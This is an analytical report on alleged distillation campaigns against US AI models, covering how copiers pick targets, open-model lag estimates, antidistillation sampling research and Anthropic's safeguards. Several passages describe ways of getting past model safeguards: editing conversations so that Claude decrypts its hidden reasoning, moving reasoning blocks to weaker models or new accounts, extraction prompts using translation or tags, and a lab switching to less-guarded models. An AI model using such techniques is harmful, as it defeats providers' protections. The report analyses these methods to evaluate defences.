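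The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot copied the model within weeks of its release, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. However, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt, and says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources, such as resellers. Without an explanation for the discrepancy, the claim about Fable is weaker evidence than the cases Anthropic describes in detail.

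### How copiers choose a target

MiniMax's campaign is the clearest sign that copiers prefer stronger models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The later campaigns also concentrated on Opus, Anthropic's strongest line apart from Fable and Mythos, even though the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku were available.

This shows what copiers expect a finished copy to be worth, which is different from how much a student learns per query. MiniMax could not have trained and compared students within a day, so it must have assumed the newer model would be a better source. The experiments described earlier show that this assumption can be wrong, especially for small students. MiniMax also kept sending more than half its traffic elsewhere, perhaps because the older models were good enough for some tasks or it wanted to test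 the new one first.

A customer who pays extra for a stronger model presumably expects extra value from it, so price would normally make the choice of model more informative. But many of these accounts relied on stolen cards, stolen credentials or shared subscriptions, and a copier who doesn't pay the full price has less reason to consider whether the strongest model is worth it.

Safeguards can matter more than capability when a developer chooses which model to copy. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and looked for a US model to solve them. They started with Fable, but its cyber safeguards interfered with the results. They then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic says they switched expressly because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model supplied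 most of the solutions, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to publicise a success for its safeguards, but even by its account, Zhipu still ended up with a leading model as its main teacher. If only one company protects its models, copiers may therefore switch to the least guarded strong model, and overall copying may fall only if several companies protect theirs.

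Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, probably because neither is open to the general public. The lack of attempts is therefore not evidence of how easy or hard the models are to learn from. The most capable model is not necessarily the most exposed, because a developer can sell a weaker model widely and keep a stronger one for selected customers.

Copiers also use models that are far from the frontier. According to the US advisory, StepFun took data from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, as well as from much stronger ones. Moonshot's sources included gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The advisory doesn't give the amount of data taken from each model, so some of these may have supplied only a little.

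Published research helps show how copiers divide work between models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, and translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a February 2026 paper, another team was still using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. A strong model seems most useful for answers that cheaper models can't supply, and an older one is often good enough for translation and planning.

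### How much the exchange counts show

Anthropic's totals include only the copying it detected, and they probably miss some because the transcripts SenseTime bought came from people who looked like ordinary users. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade in conversations as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic may also have attributed some exchanges to the wrong company, because resellers mix traffic from many customers, and some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

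Anthropic's total rose from about 16 million exchanges in its first report to about 190 million in its second. Copying may have grown rapidly, but the increase is not a reliable measure of growth because Anthropic had also improved its detection and the two reports cover different companies and periods.

The totals also combine uses that teach a student model very different amounts. During ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean outputs it had already collected, so one training example could account for two or more exchanges. A grade transfers much less information than a written solution. A mark from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, while a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Grades can still be valuable, because training can use them to reinforce the student's better attempts.

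When Moonshot returned Claude's response to a customer, it had bought or stolen a service it could resell, whether or not it later trained on the exchange. In the ten-day period that Anthropic describes, Moonshot forwarded about 30,000 requests a day, compared with its overall average of 250,000 a day. If that period was typical, forwarded requests made up about an eighth of its total.

If Alibaba kept only one exchange in every hundred, it would still have about 1.5 million training examples, 300 times as many as each student in Yang and colleagues' experiments received from a single teacher. But more data doesn't guarantee a proportionally better student. In its own research, Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it published no scores. A company might also collect far more than it can use, in case it loses access.

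The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap open-weight models, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. The US agencies published their advisory shortly before talks with China on AI security, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that the talks explain the timing.

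These interests are a reason to be careful with the estimates of scale and harm, but the basic accusation is still plausible. Several companies reported similar methods, and Chinese researchers have openly described training on US models' outputs. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The published research doesn't depend on the providers' detection systems, and it confirms that distillation from US models is common in China. But the published projects are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, so they can't confirm the size of those campaigns.

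### Chinese responses

Chinese officials have defended distillation in general and rejected accusations of systematic copying. In April 2026, China's embassy called a White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. In September, Martindale reports, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models.

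The first of these responses is partly persuasive, since US developers distil their own models and sell distillation as a service. It doesn't address the more specific accusations about stolen cards, false identities and customers' private data being sent to Claude without their knowledge. The US agencies suspect that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns. The documents in the Reuters review show the government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper, but they contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

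Replies from the accused companies are harder to find. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' questions about its research. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood points out that DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1 in a paper. But "external data" can mean many things, so this is not an admission that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

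If large-scale copying works, the companies that do it should stay close behind the models they copy. Many leading open-weight models come from the accused companies. All four of the important releases that Lambert lists between February and August 2026 came from Zhipu or Moonshot. Researchers usually measure the delay in time:

Lag = date an open model reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

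For example, if a closed model first scored 80 in March and an open model first scored 80 in July, the lag is four months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The delay seems longer for hacking and related skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. These estimates can be set beside AISI's figures from the previous section:

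| Source | Models or period | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | Average, as of September 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open models, as of September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

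AISI's two estimates suggest that the lag on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's estimate for a newer model is no lower, even though Zhipu had collected hacking solutions from US models before releasing it. This effort may have achieved little, or it may have helped Zhipu keep up with leaders that were improving quickly. The tests also differ, so the two GLM results don't show that the lag grew again.

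For general capability, the 93-day gap in December looks better than the four-month average in September, but it comes from a different measure and a single model. The gap also jumps whenever a company releases a new model, so an estimate made just after a strong open release can be very different from one made a few weeks earlier. Mozilla reports a gap of 5 points on Epoch AI's index at the start of September, compared with an average of 8.

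Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once the leaders score close to 100%, they can't score much higher, so followers seem to catch up even if the leaders are still improving in other ways. A benchmark hard enough for today's leaders has the opposite problem, since most older models would score close to zero.

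A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

Ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 2.4, and the leaders would have a larger advantage in the work they could do.

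Mozilla estimates that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is risky, and especially doubtful for companies that rely on copying. A copier can learn quickly from an existing model, but it should slow down as it approaches the leader, because it can't collect answers from a model the leader hasn't built yet.

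The lag therefore doesn't show whether stronger models are easier to copy. If they were, and nothing else changed, the lag should have shrunk steadily as the leaders improved. But followers have also gained money, experience and better models to start from, while providers have hidden more of their models' reasoning. Any of these changes could hide the effect of the leaders' capability on the lag.

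Comparing companies is not much help in measuring the effect of distillation either. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot, so money alone doesn't determine who stays close. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could Amazon's priorities, Ergo's size or the quality of Amazon's research.

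Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, but this doesn't prove that Moonshot made the progress independently. Although Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos, Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5, a public model of the same class, as the US agencies say it did for the earlier Kimi K3. It could also have learned from other companies' models. To rule out copying, researchers would need to know what was in Moonshot's training data.

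### How much distillation explains

Sources disagree about how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, as AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered measurements, and each has a reason to prefer its own account. US officials want to show that copying does serious harm, while people close to the developers likely want credit for their work.

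The two accounts may not conflict as much as they seem to, because distillation and a laboratory's own research can make each other more effective. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either alone. Suppose a laboratory's model would get these invented scores:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither distillation nor the laboratory's own reinforcement learning | 60 |
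| Distillation only | 68 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70 |
| Both | 82 |

Distillation and reinforcement learning together add 22 points. The final score would fall by 12 points without distillation and by 14 without reinforcement learning, so an official could say that more than half the gain depended on distillation, and an engineer could say the same about the laboratory's own reinforcement learning. These shares add up to more than 100%, and any method of dividing the gain between the two requires an arbitrary choice.

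Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. Lawfare also cites a Chinese blogger's report that limited computing power and cash kept the model to text only. Access to US models' answers may have reduced these problems, but it didn't prevent them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power liked distillation because they could query an expensive model once and reuse the answer many times.

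The copiers also gained from Claude in ways other than distillation. Alibaba used it to help build internal software, create tasks for reinforcement learning and study new model designs. SenseTime used it to write the distillation software and monitor training runs. These improvements would look like the companies' own engineering, even though a US model had done some of the work. Stronger models are probably more useful for these tasks too, and blocking distillation alone would not remove everything a rival gains from access.

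Someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service while it was forwarding requests to Claude might have measured Claude's ability instead. Tests run independently on downloaded weights avoid this problem, so they are a safer basis for estimating the lag.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to sanction the companies responsible, but accept that the amount of capability transferred is unclear and disputed. They point out that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training and don't always improve the result. They also credit Chinese companies with real advances of their own. These concessions deserve weight because they make sanctions harder to argue for.

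In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of copying US models on an industrial scale but said they could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up as providers get better at detecting distillation.

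If that argument is right, followers that depend mainly on copying should fall further behind as providers block more of it, while those that depend mainly on their own research should hold their position. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag shows no sign that followers are falling further behind, but Moonshot may have trained the model partly on data collected before the newest safeguards. The models that followers release in 2027 will be a better test, unless their developers have found another way to get the same data.

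## Tests of defences against copying

A provider wants its model's answers to be useful to customers but poor material for training a copy. In small experiments, researchers have partly achieved this by changing how a model chooses its words, but most of the protection disappeared once the copier adapted. On its own service, Anthropic instead restricts access to the reasoning behind the answers. It estimates that copiers now collect 90% to 99% less of that reasoning, although no highly sophisticated attacker had tested the full set of safeguards when it published the figure.

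### Antidistillation sampling

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways, some of which teach a student model more than others. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider favour the continuations that teach less. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. Customers never see the proxy.

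The provider first picks a task to protect, such as maths, and a measure ℓ of the proxy's error on that task. For each possible next token a, it then needs to know how one small training step on that token would change the error:

Δ(a) = ℓ(θ + η∇log P(a)) − ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, P(a) is the probability that the proxy gives to token a, and η is the step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇log P(a) makes a more likely. If Δ(a) is positive, training on a would make the proxy worse at the task, so the provider wants the teacher to use it.

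Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But when the step is small, Δ(a) is proportional to the product ∇ℓ · ∇log P(a), and the order of the two gradients makes no difference. The provider can therefore turn the calculation around. Instead of measuring how training on a token changes the proxy's error, it can measure how making the proxy slightly worse changes the token's probability. It calculates ∇ℓ once, stores a second proxy P′ with the parameters θ + ε∇ℓ, where ε is a very small number, and compares the two:

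Δ̂(a) = (log P′(a) − log P(a)) / ε

One pass through each proxy gives an estimate for the entire vocabulary. The tokens that the damaged proxy finds more likely than the original does are the ones that would set a student back. The teacher T then picks its next token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log T(a)/τ + λΔ̂(a))

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ controls the strength of the defence. This invented example has three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

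| Token | Teacher's own probability | Δ̂ | Probability with λ = 0.5 | Probability with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −1 | 44% | 7% |
| next | 30% | 0 | 36% | 27% |
| well | 10% | +1 | 20% | 66% |

With a weak defence, the teacher still outputs its most probable token most often, but a strong defence usually makes it output a token to which it assigned a low probability, and may impair its reasoning.

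Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on maths problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The proxy and student come from different families, so the experiment showed that the harm can carry over to a model the provider had not prepared for. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which also makes a teacher's output worse for training. To push the student below its score before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher solved only 20% of problems. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still solve 70% when the student was pushed below that score.

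The student in this experiment trained on every trace exactly as the teacher wrote it. A real copier can inspect the traces and drop the bad ones.

### A game between provider and copier

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, add a copier who responds to the defence. In their model, the provider starts with a teacher T and releases an altered version R. The copier collects R's answers and decides how much weight to give each one in training, which amounts to training on a different distribution of answers, E. The value v(x, y) measures how much the answer y to the prompt x would help the student. The provider wants the average value to be low and the copier wants it to be high:

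min over R, max over E, of the average v(x, y) when answers come from E

Both sides face a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence. R can differ from T by at most ε on average, which restricts how much the provider can degrade its own service. E can differ from R by at most ρ, since a copier who only reweights answers can't use any that the teacher never gave. For a passive copier, ρ is zero.

If the other side's choice is fixed, each side has a simple best response:

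E(y|x) ∝ R(y|x) × e^(ηv(x, y))

R(y|x) ∝ T(y|x) × e^(−λv(x, y))

The copier gives more weight to valuable answers, and the provider makes them rarer. η and λ depend on the two budgets. Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's best response when v measures how much a training step on the answer would reduce the student's error.

In the model, ε sets the trade-off between usefulness and protection. When ε is zero, customers and the copier both get the original teacher's answers. A larger ε increases protection by moving the answers further from the original. But ε is an imperfect measure of what customers lose. Rewording a correct proof can use up much of the allowed change without harming anyone, while one wrong digit may use very little and ruin the answer.

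Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper defence, which they call Product-of-Experts. They treat an answer as valuable when the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy P does, so v = log T − log P. Substituting this into the provider's best response gives:

R ∝ T × e^(−γ(log T − log P)) = T^(1−γ) × P^γ

The symbol γ replaces λ and sets the proxy's share of the mixture. In practice, the provider applies the formula to one token at a time. As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% while the proxy gives it 20%. With γ at 0.65, the released model picks that token 47% of the time. Mixing changes the teacher's probabilities little where the teacher and proxy agree. For each token, the provider needs only one extra pass through a small model and does not need to compute gradients.

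### How much an adaptive copier recovers

The adaptive copier in these experiments uses the first best response. At each training step, it estimates how much each trace in a small batch would reduce the student's error on a separate set of problems. It then weights each trace in proportion to e^(ηv), where v is the estimated reduction. If η is 1 and two traces have values of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of their combined weight. One trace that the method would largely ignore consisted mostly of the word "raiding" repeated.

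The teacher, proxy and student were the same as in Savani and colleagues' experiments. These are the results for settings at which the two defences cost the teacher similar amounts of accuracy:

| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
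| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K's school maths problems, antidistillation sampling cut the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also cut the teacher's score by 5 points, so customers lost about as much accuracy as the adaptive student did, and each answer took almost three times as long to generate. Few providers would accept that trade-off. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by almost 6.

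On MATH, a set of competition problems, the defences did less harm to the teacher, which lost less than 2 points. But the student learned little from this teacher even without a defence, so there was less copying to prevent. The results also varied a lot between runs. The passive student's 9.0% with Product-of-Experts has a standard error of almost 3 points.

This copier was also fairly weak. It never sent a new query, rewrote a trace or asked another model to fix one, so Allouah and colleagues describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound. It also didn't continue with reinforcement learning, a step that nearly erased the difference between real and reconstructed traces in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. However, the copier needed a set of problems with known answers to judge the traces, which is easy to get for school maths but harder for open-ended work. Filtering out bad traces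 recovered some of the lost accuracy, though much less than reweighting did.

Customers who read the reasoning also care whether they can follow it. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on whether each step was identifiable, relevant and possible to check. Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. One person rated 30 of the traces without knowing which teacher produced them, and their scores differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average.

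Neither study varied the teacher's strength, so they don't show whether a frontier model would be easier or harder to protect. However, the Product-of-Experts formula suggests that customers could lose more useful answers as the gap between the teacher and freely available models grows. The formula suppresses answers to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than a small proxy model does. For a frontier model, those will often be the answers customers are paying for, since they could get the rest from a cheaper model. A larger proxy would narrow the difference and preserve more of the teacher's ability for customers, but it would also expose more of it to the copier.

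### Comparisons of many defences

The provider can also alter an answer after the teacher has written it. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine such defences, using Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The copier collected answers to 10,000 prompts about maths, programming and general subjects. There were three kinds of defence:

| Kind of defence | What the provider does | Versions tested |
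|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Has another model paraphrase the answer | Light, moderate and heavy |
| Poisoning | Replaces some answers with plausible wrong ones | 5%, 15% and 30% of answers |
| Throttling | Withholds part of the answer | Worked steps removed, or a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens |

Jiang tested each student on maths, programming and conversation, which gave 27 combinations of defence and test. In all but one, the student kept at least 93% of the score it would have reached with no defence. The exception was in maths, where removing the worked steps cut the MATH-500 score from 67.8 to 31.4. Removing them had no such effect on programming, where the code itself contains most of what the student needs. Heavy paraphrasing raised the MATH-500 score to 69.4. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but raised the programming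 score from 91.5 to 93.9, a difference of four problems out of 164.

Jiang concludes that most of these defences don't work. The experiment supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because the student may have had little to gain from the teacher. In the experiments on reconstructed reasoning described earlier, the same student model scored 71.2 on MATH-500 before any distillation. If it started at a similar level here, learning from the undefended teacher made it slightly worse at maths, so there was no gain for a defence to prevent. The fall to 31.4 would then mean only that training on bare answers damaged a capable student, and a copier who saw that result would go back to the undistilled student.

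The copier was also the simplest possible, asking each question once and training on whatever came back. Jiang correctly reasons that a defence that fails against this copier would also fail against a better one. But success against this copier doesn't show that removing the worked steps would stop a better one, which could reconstruct them. Against poisoning, a better copier could ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Ordinary customers would have more trouble, since a service that answers 30% of questions wrongly is useless for most purposes.

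The benchmark by Liu and colleagues, from October 2026, tested ten defences, each against several copying methods with 1,000 queries. The defences have four different aims:

| Aim | Number of defences | When the defence acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a copier's queries | 3 | Before the teacher answers |
| Make answers worse for training | 3 | When the teacher answers |
| Leave a detectable mark in the student | 3 | When the teacher answers, with a check after training |
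| Show that a student came from the teacher | 1 | After training |

Three of the defences make the teacher's answers less useful for training other models. One is antidistillation sampling. Another, DOGe, retrains only the teacher's final layer so that its probabilities differ as much as possible from a proxy model's. The third rewrites the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished. Allouah and colleagues also examined this third method and found that it could badly damage the quality of the traces.

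Liu and colleagues found that the effectiveness of defences varied with the copying method. This weakens most of the earlier evidence, because researchers who propose a defence often test it against a single method, and a provider can't choose which method a copier will use.

The benchmark includes two adaptive attacks, both aimed at hidden marks. The copier either paraphrased the teacher's answers or translated them into French and back before training on them. This could weaken the mark, but it could also make the student less capable and less like its teacher, so a mark may hinder even a copier who tries to remove it. However, a mark only gives the owner evidence after the copying has happened, and by then the copier may have published the student's weights.

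A budget of 1,000 queries is also far smaller than the largest campaigns against Claude, which spread millions of exchanges over thousands of accounts. A detector that does well on a batch of queries from one source could miss a copier who sends only a few hundred from each account. A defence that makes 1,000 answers less useful might matter little to someone who can collect several million and discard most of them.

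### How Anthropic's safeguards work

At first, Anthropic relied on recognising copiers by their behaviour. In February 2026, it described classifiers for typical distillation prompts and tools for spotting accounts that act together. Tens of thousands of variations on an ordinary request, such as one for a rigorous data analysis, look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts. The company also shared technical details of the attacks with other laboratories and cloud providers. It tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and startups, because copiers had most often opened fraudulent accounts through programmes for these groups. These measures didn't prevent Alibaba's much larger campaign, which began in May.

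The newer safeguards concentrate on Claude's reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way to recover it from the encrypted blocks that a customer's program sends back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, copiers could get Claude to decrypt and print a block by editing the conversation that came before it. The API now makes up to three checks when a block comes back:

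| Check | What it is meant to stop | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions, tools and messages before the block are unchanged | Editing a conversation so that Claude reveals its reasoning | The API rejects the request, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option |
| The current model may read the block | Moving reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards | The API drops the block |
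| The block belongs to this account or a linked one | Moving collected conversations to a new account after a ban | The API drops the block |

The rules are strictest for the most capable models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the first check applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but a copier can avoid the check on those four models by buying or stealing an older account.

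A second safeguard, a two-stage classifier, screens for attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it has blocked attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which 许 describes as close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The classifier runs on Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5.

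Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the bans often came less than two hours after a campaign began. Quick bans limit how much a copier can collect before paying for another account, but resellers have replaced accounts in large numbers.

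### What the 90% to 99% fall measures

Anthropic calls its estimate early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which restates the same range.

The estimate is only as good as Anthropic's ability to detect copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copiers used to extract 100 units of reasoning that Anthropic noticed and 10 that it missed. After the new safeguards, they extract 5 that it notices and 30 that it misses, because some have switched to a method it doesn't recognise. Anthropic would report a fall of 95%, but the true fall, from 110 to 35, would be 68%. There is no evidence that this has happened, but copiers have a strong reason to look for such methods, and at least one laboratory has searched for them systematically.

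The estimate measures how much reasoning copiers collect, not how good their student models become. Cutting a student's data to a hundredth doesn't cut what it learns to a hundredth, and even 1% of a campaign the size of Alibaba's would be far more data than Yang and colleagues' students received. Copiers can also still collect Claude's answers and summaries and reconstruct the missing reasoning from them. To measure how much the safeguards protect Claude, Anthropic would have to train one student on what a copier could collect before the change and another on what a copier can collect now.

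On the other hand, this is the only evidence here from real copiers with money at stake. They were free to adapt, and some clearly did, since Anthropic says the classifier blocks new kinds of attack. But Radar Digital reports that the company has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last. The largest Chinese laboratories have the skill and the motive to make such an attempt. They may also decide that a less protected model is easier to copy, in which case the number would stay low even though the safeguards had not withstood a serious attack.

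### False alarms

Even a very low error rate affects many people when a service is large. If Claude received 100 million legitimate requests and wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, the upper limit of what Anthropic reports, it would block 100,000 legitimate requests.

How far Anthropic can trust an alarm depends on how many copiers there are. If the classifier caught 95% of copiers' requests, another invented figure, the results would be:

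| Copiers' requests | Correctly blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 9% |

If the safeguards drive most copiers away, most of the remaining alarms will be false, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. A provider that bans accounts after a single alarm would mostly ban innocent customers. Anthropic's tighter limits apply to accounts that repeatedly try to copy a model, which should reduce the problem as long as false alarms are spread randomly across accounts.

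Blocked requests may be unevenly distributed among customers. Someone whose work involves asking Claude to explain or translate its earlier steps could set off the classifier repeatedly, while most customers never see it. Long automated jobs are also more likely to be interrupted. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a job with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption. Anthropic charges for blocked requests when it considers the safeguard accurate enough, so customers may also have to pay for requests that Claude never answered.

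### Extra work for developers

The checks on returned reasoning have caused a different problem, because many legitimate programs edit earlier parts of a conversation. Developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, lists edits that can now cause an error. A program might update the date in its standing instructions, shorten old results to save space, add a tool halfway through a job, or summarise the early part of a long conversation and keep only the recent messages word for word. Anthropic thinks this last edit is probably the most common reason developers need to change their programs.

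Such faults can be hard to find because a developer with an older account may see no error when testing a program, while customers with newer accounts do. A program that switches from Fable 5.1 to the cheaper Opus 5.5 also loses access to Fable's reasoning for that part of the conversation, and by default the API drops that reasoning without warning.

Developers can tell the API to drop reasoning that fails the first check instead of rejecting the request. Without that reasoning, Claude may use many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix. Anthropic has also released test versions of features that summarise old messages or change tools without causing the checks to fail. People who use Claude Code or Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything. Programs that leave earlier messages unchanged may run faster and cost less because the API can reuse earlier work.

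These drawbacks are easier to justify than those of antidistillation sampling, which made the teacher less accurate for everyone and slower on every request. Most customers still get Claude's best answer, and much of the burden on developers should fade once they have updated their programs. But the false alarms will continue as long as the classifier runs, and Anthropic will probably have to keep retraining it as copiers find new ways to ask.

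## The choices developers face over access, release and disclosure

A developer has to decide who can use a model before it can decide how to protect the model from those customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model after removing cyberattack material from its training. Limiting access will often cost a developer more income than it saves from copiers, so delaying misuse is usually the better reason to do it. The delay may last only a few months, and many defenders go without the model in the meantime.

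### Who loses under each option

| Option | Main benefit | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone can use the model, including small organisations defending themselves | People whom attackers target with it, and the developer if rivals copy it |
| Vetted users only | Selected defenders can fix flaws before most attackers have a comparable model | Defenders outside the programme, and the developer, which has fewer customers |
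| Release without the hacking skill | Most customers keep the features they pay for | Defenders, who need the same skill to find and test flaws |
| No release | No outsider can query the model | Everyone outside the company, and the developer, which earns nothing from sales |

The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) investigation of American companies' use of Chinese AI indicates roughly how long the Mythos restriction remained useful. Five months after the restriction began, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can download the model, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

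Five months can still be valuable. If the selected organisations fixed a fifth of their remaining serious flaws each month (an invented rate), about a third would be left after five months, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Organisations outside the programme would benefit only where they use the same software. A small hospital might get a safer operating system, but nobody would have checked the booking system it built itself.

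Attackers can use any model that is free. The committee cites public reports that someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker used an open-source testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Defenders use free models too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that open-weight models helped the AI platform Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents when they attacked it during a test in July. A company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access to a restricted model.

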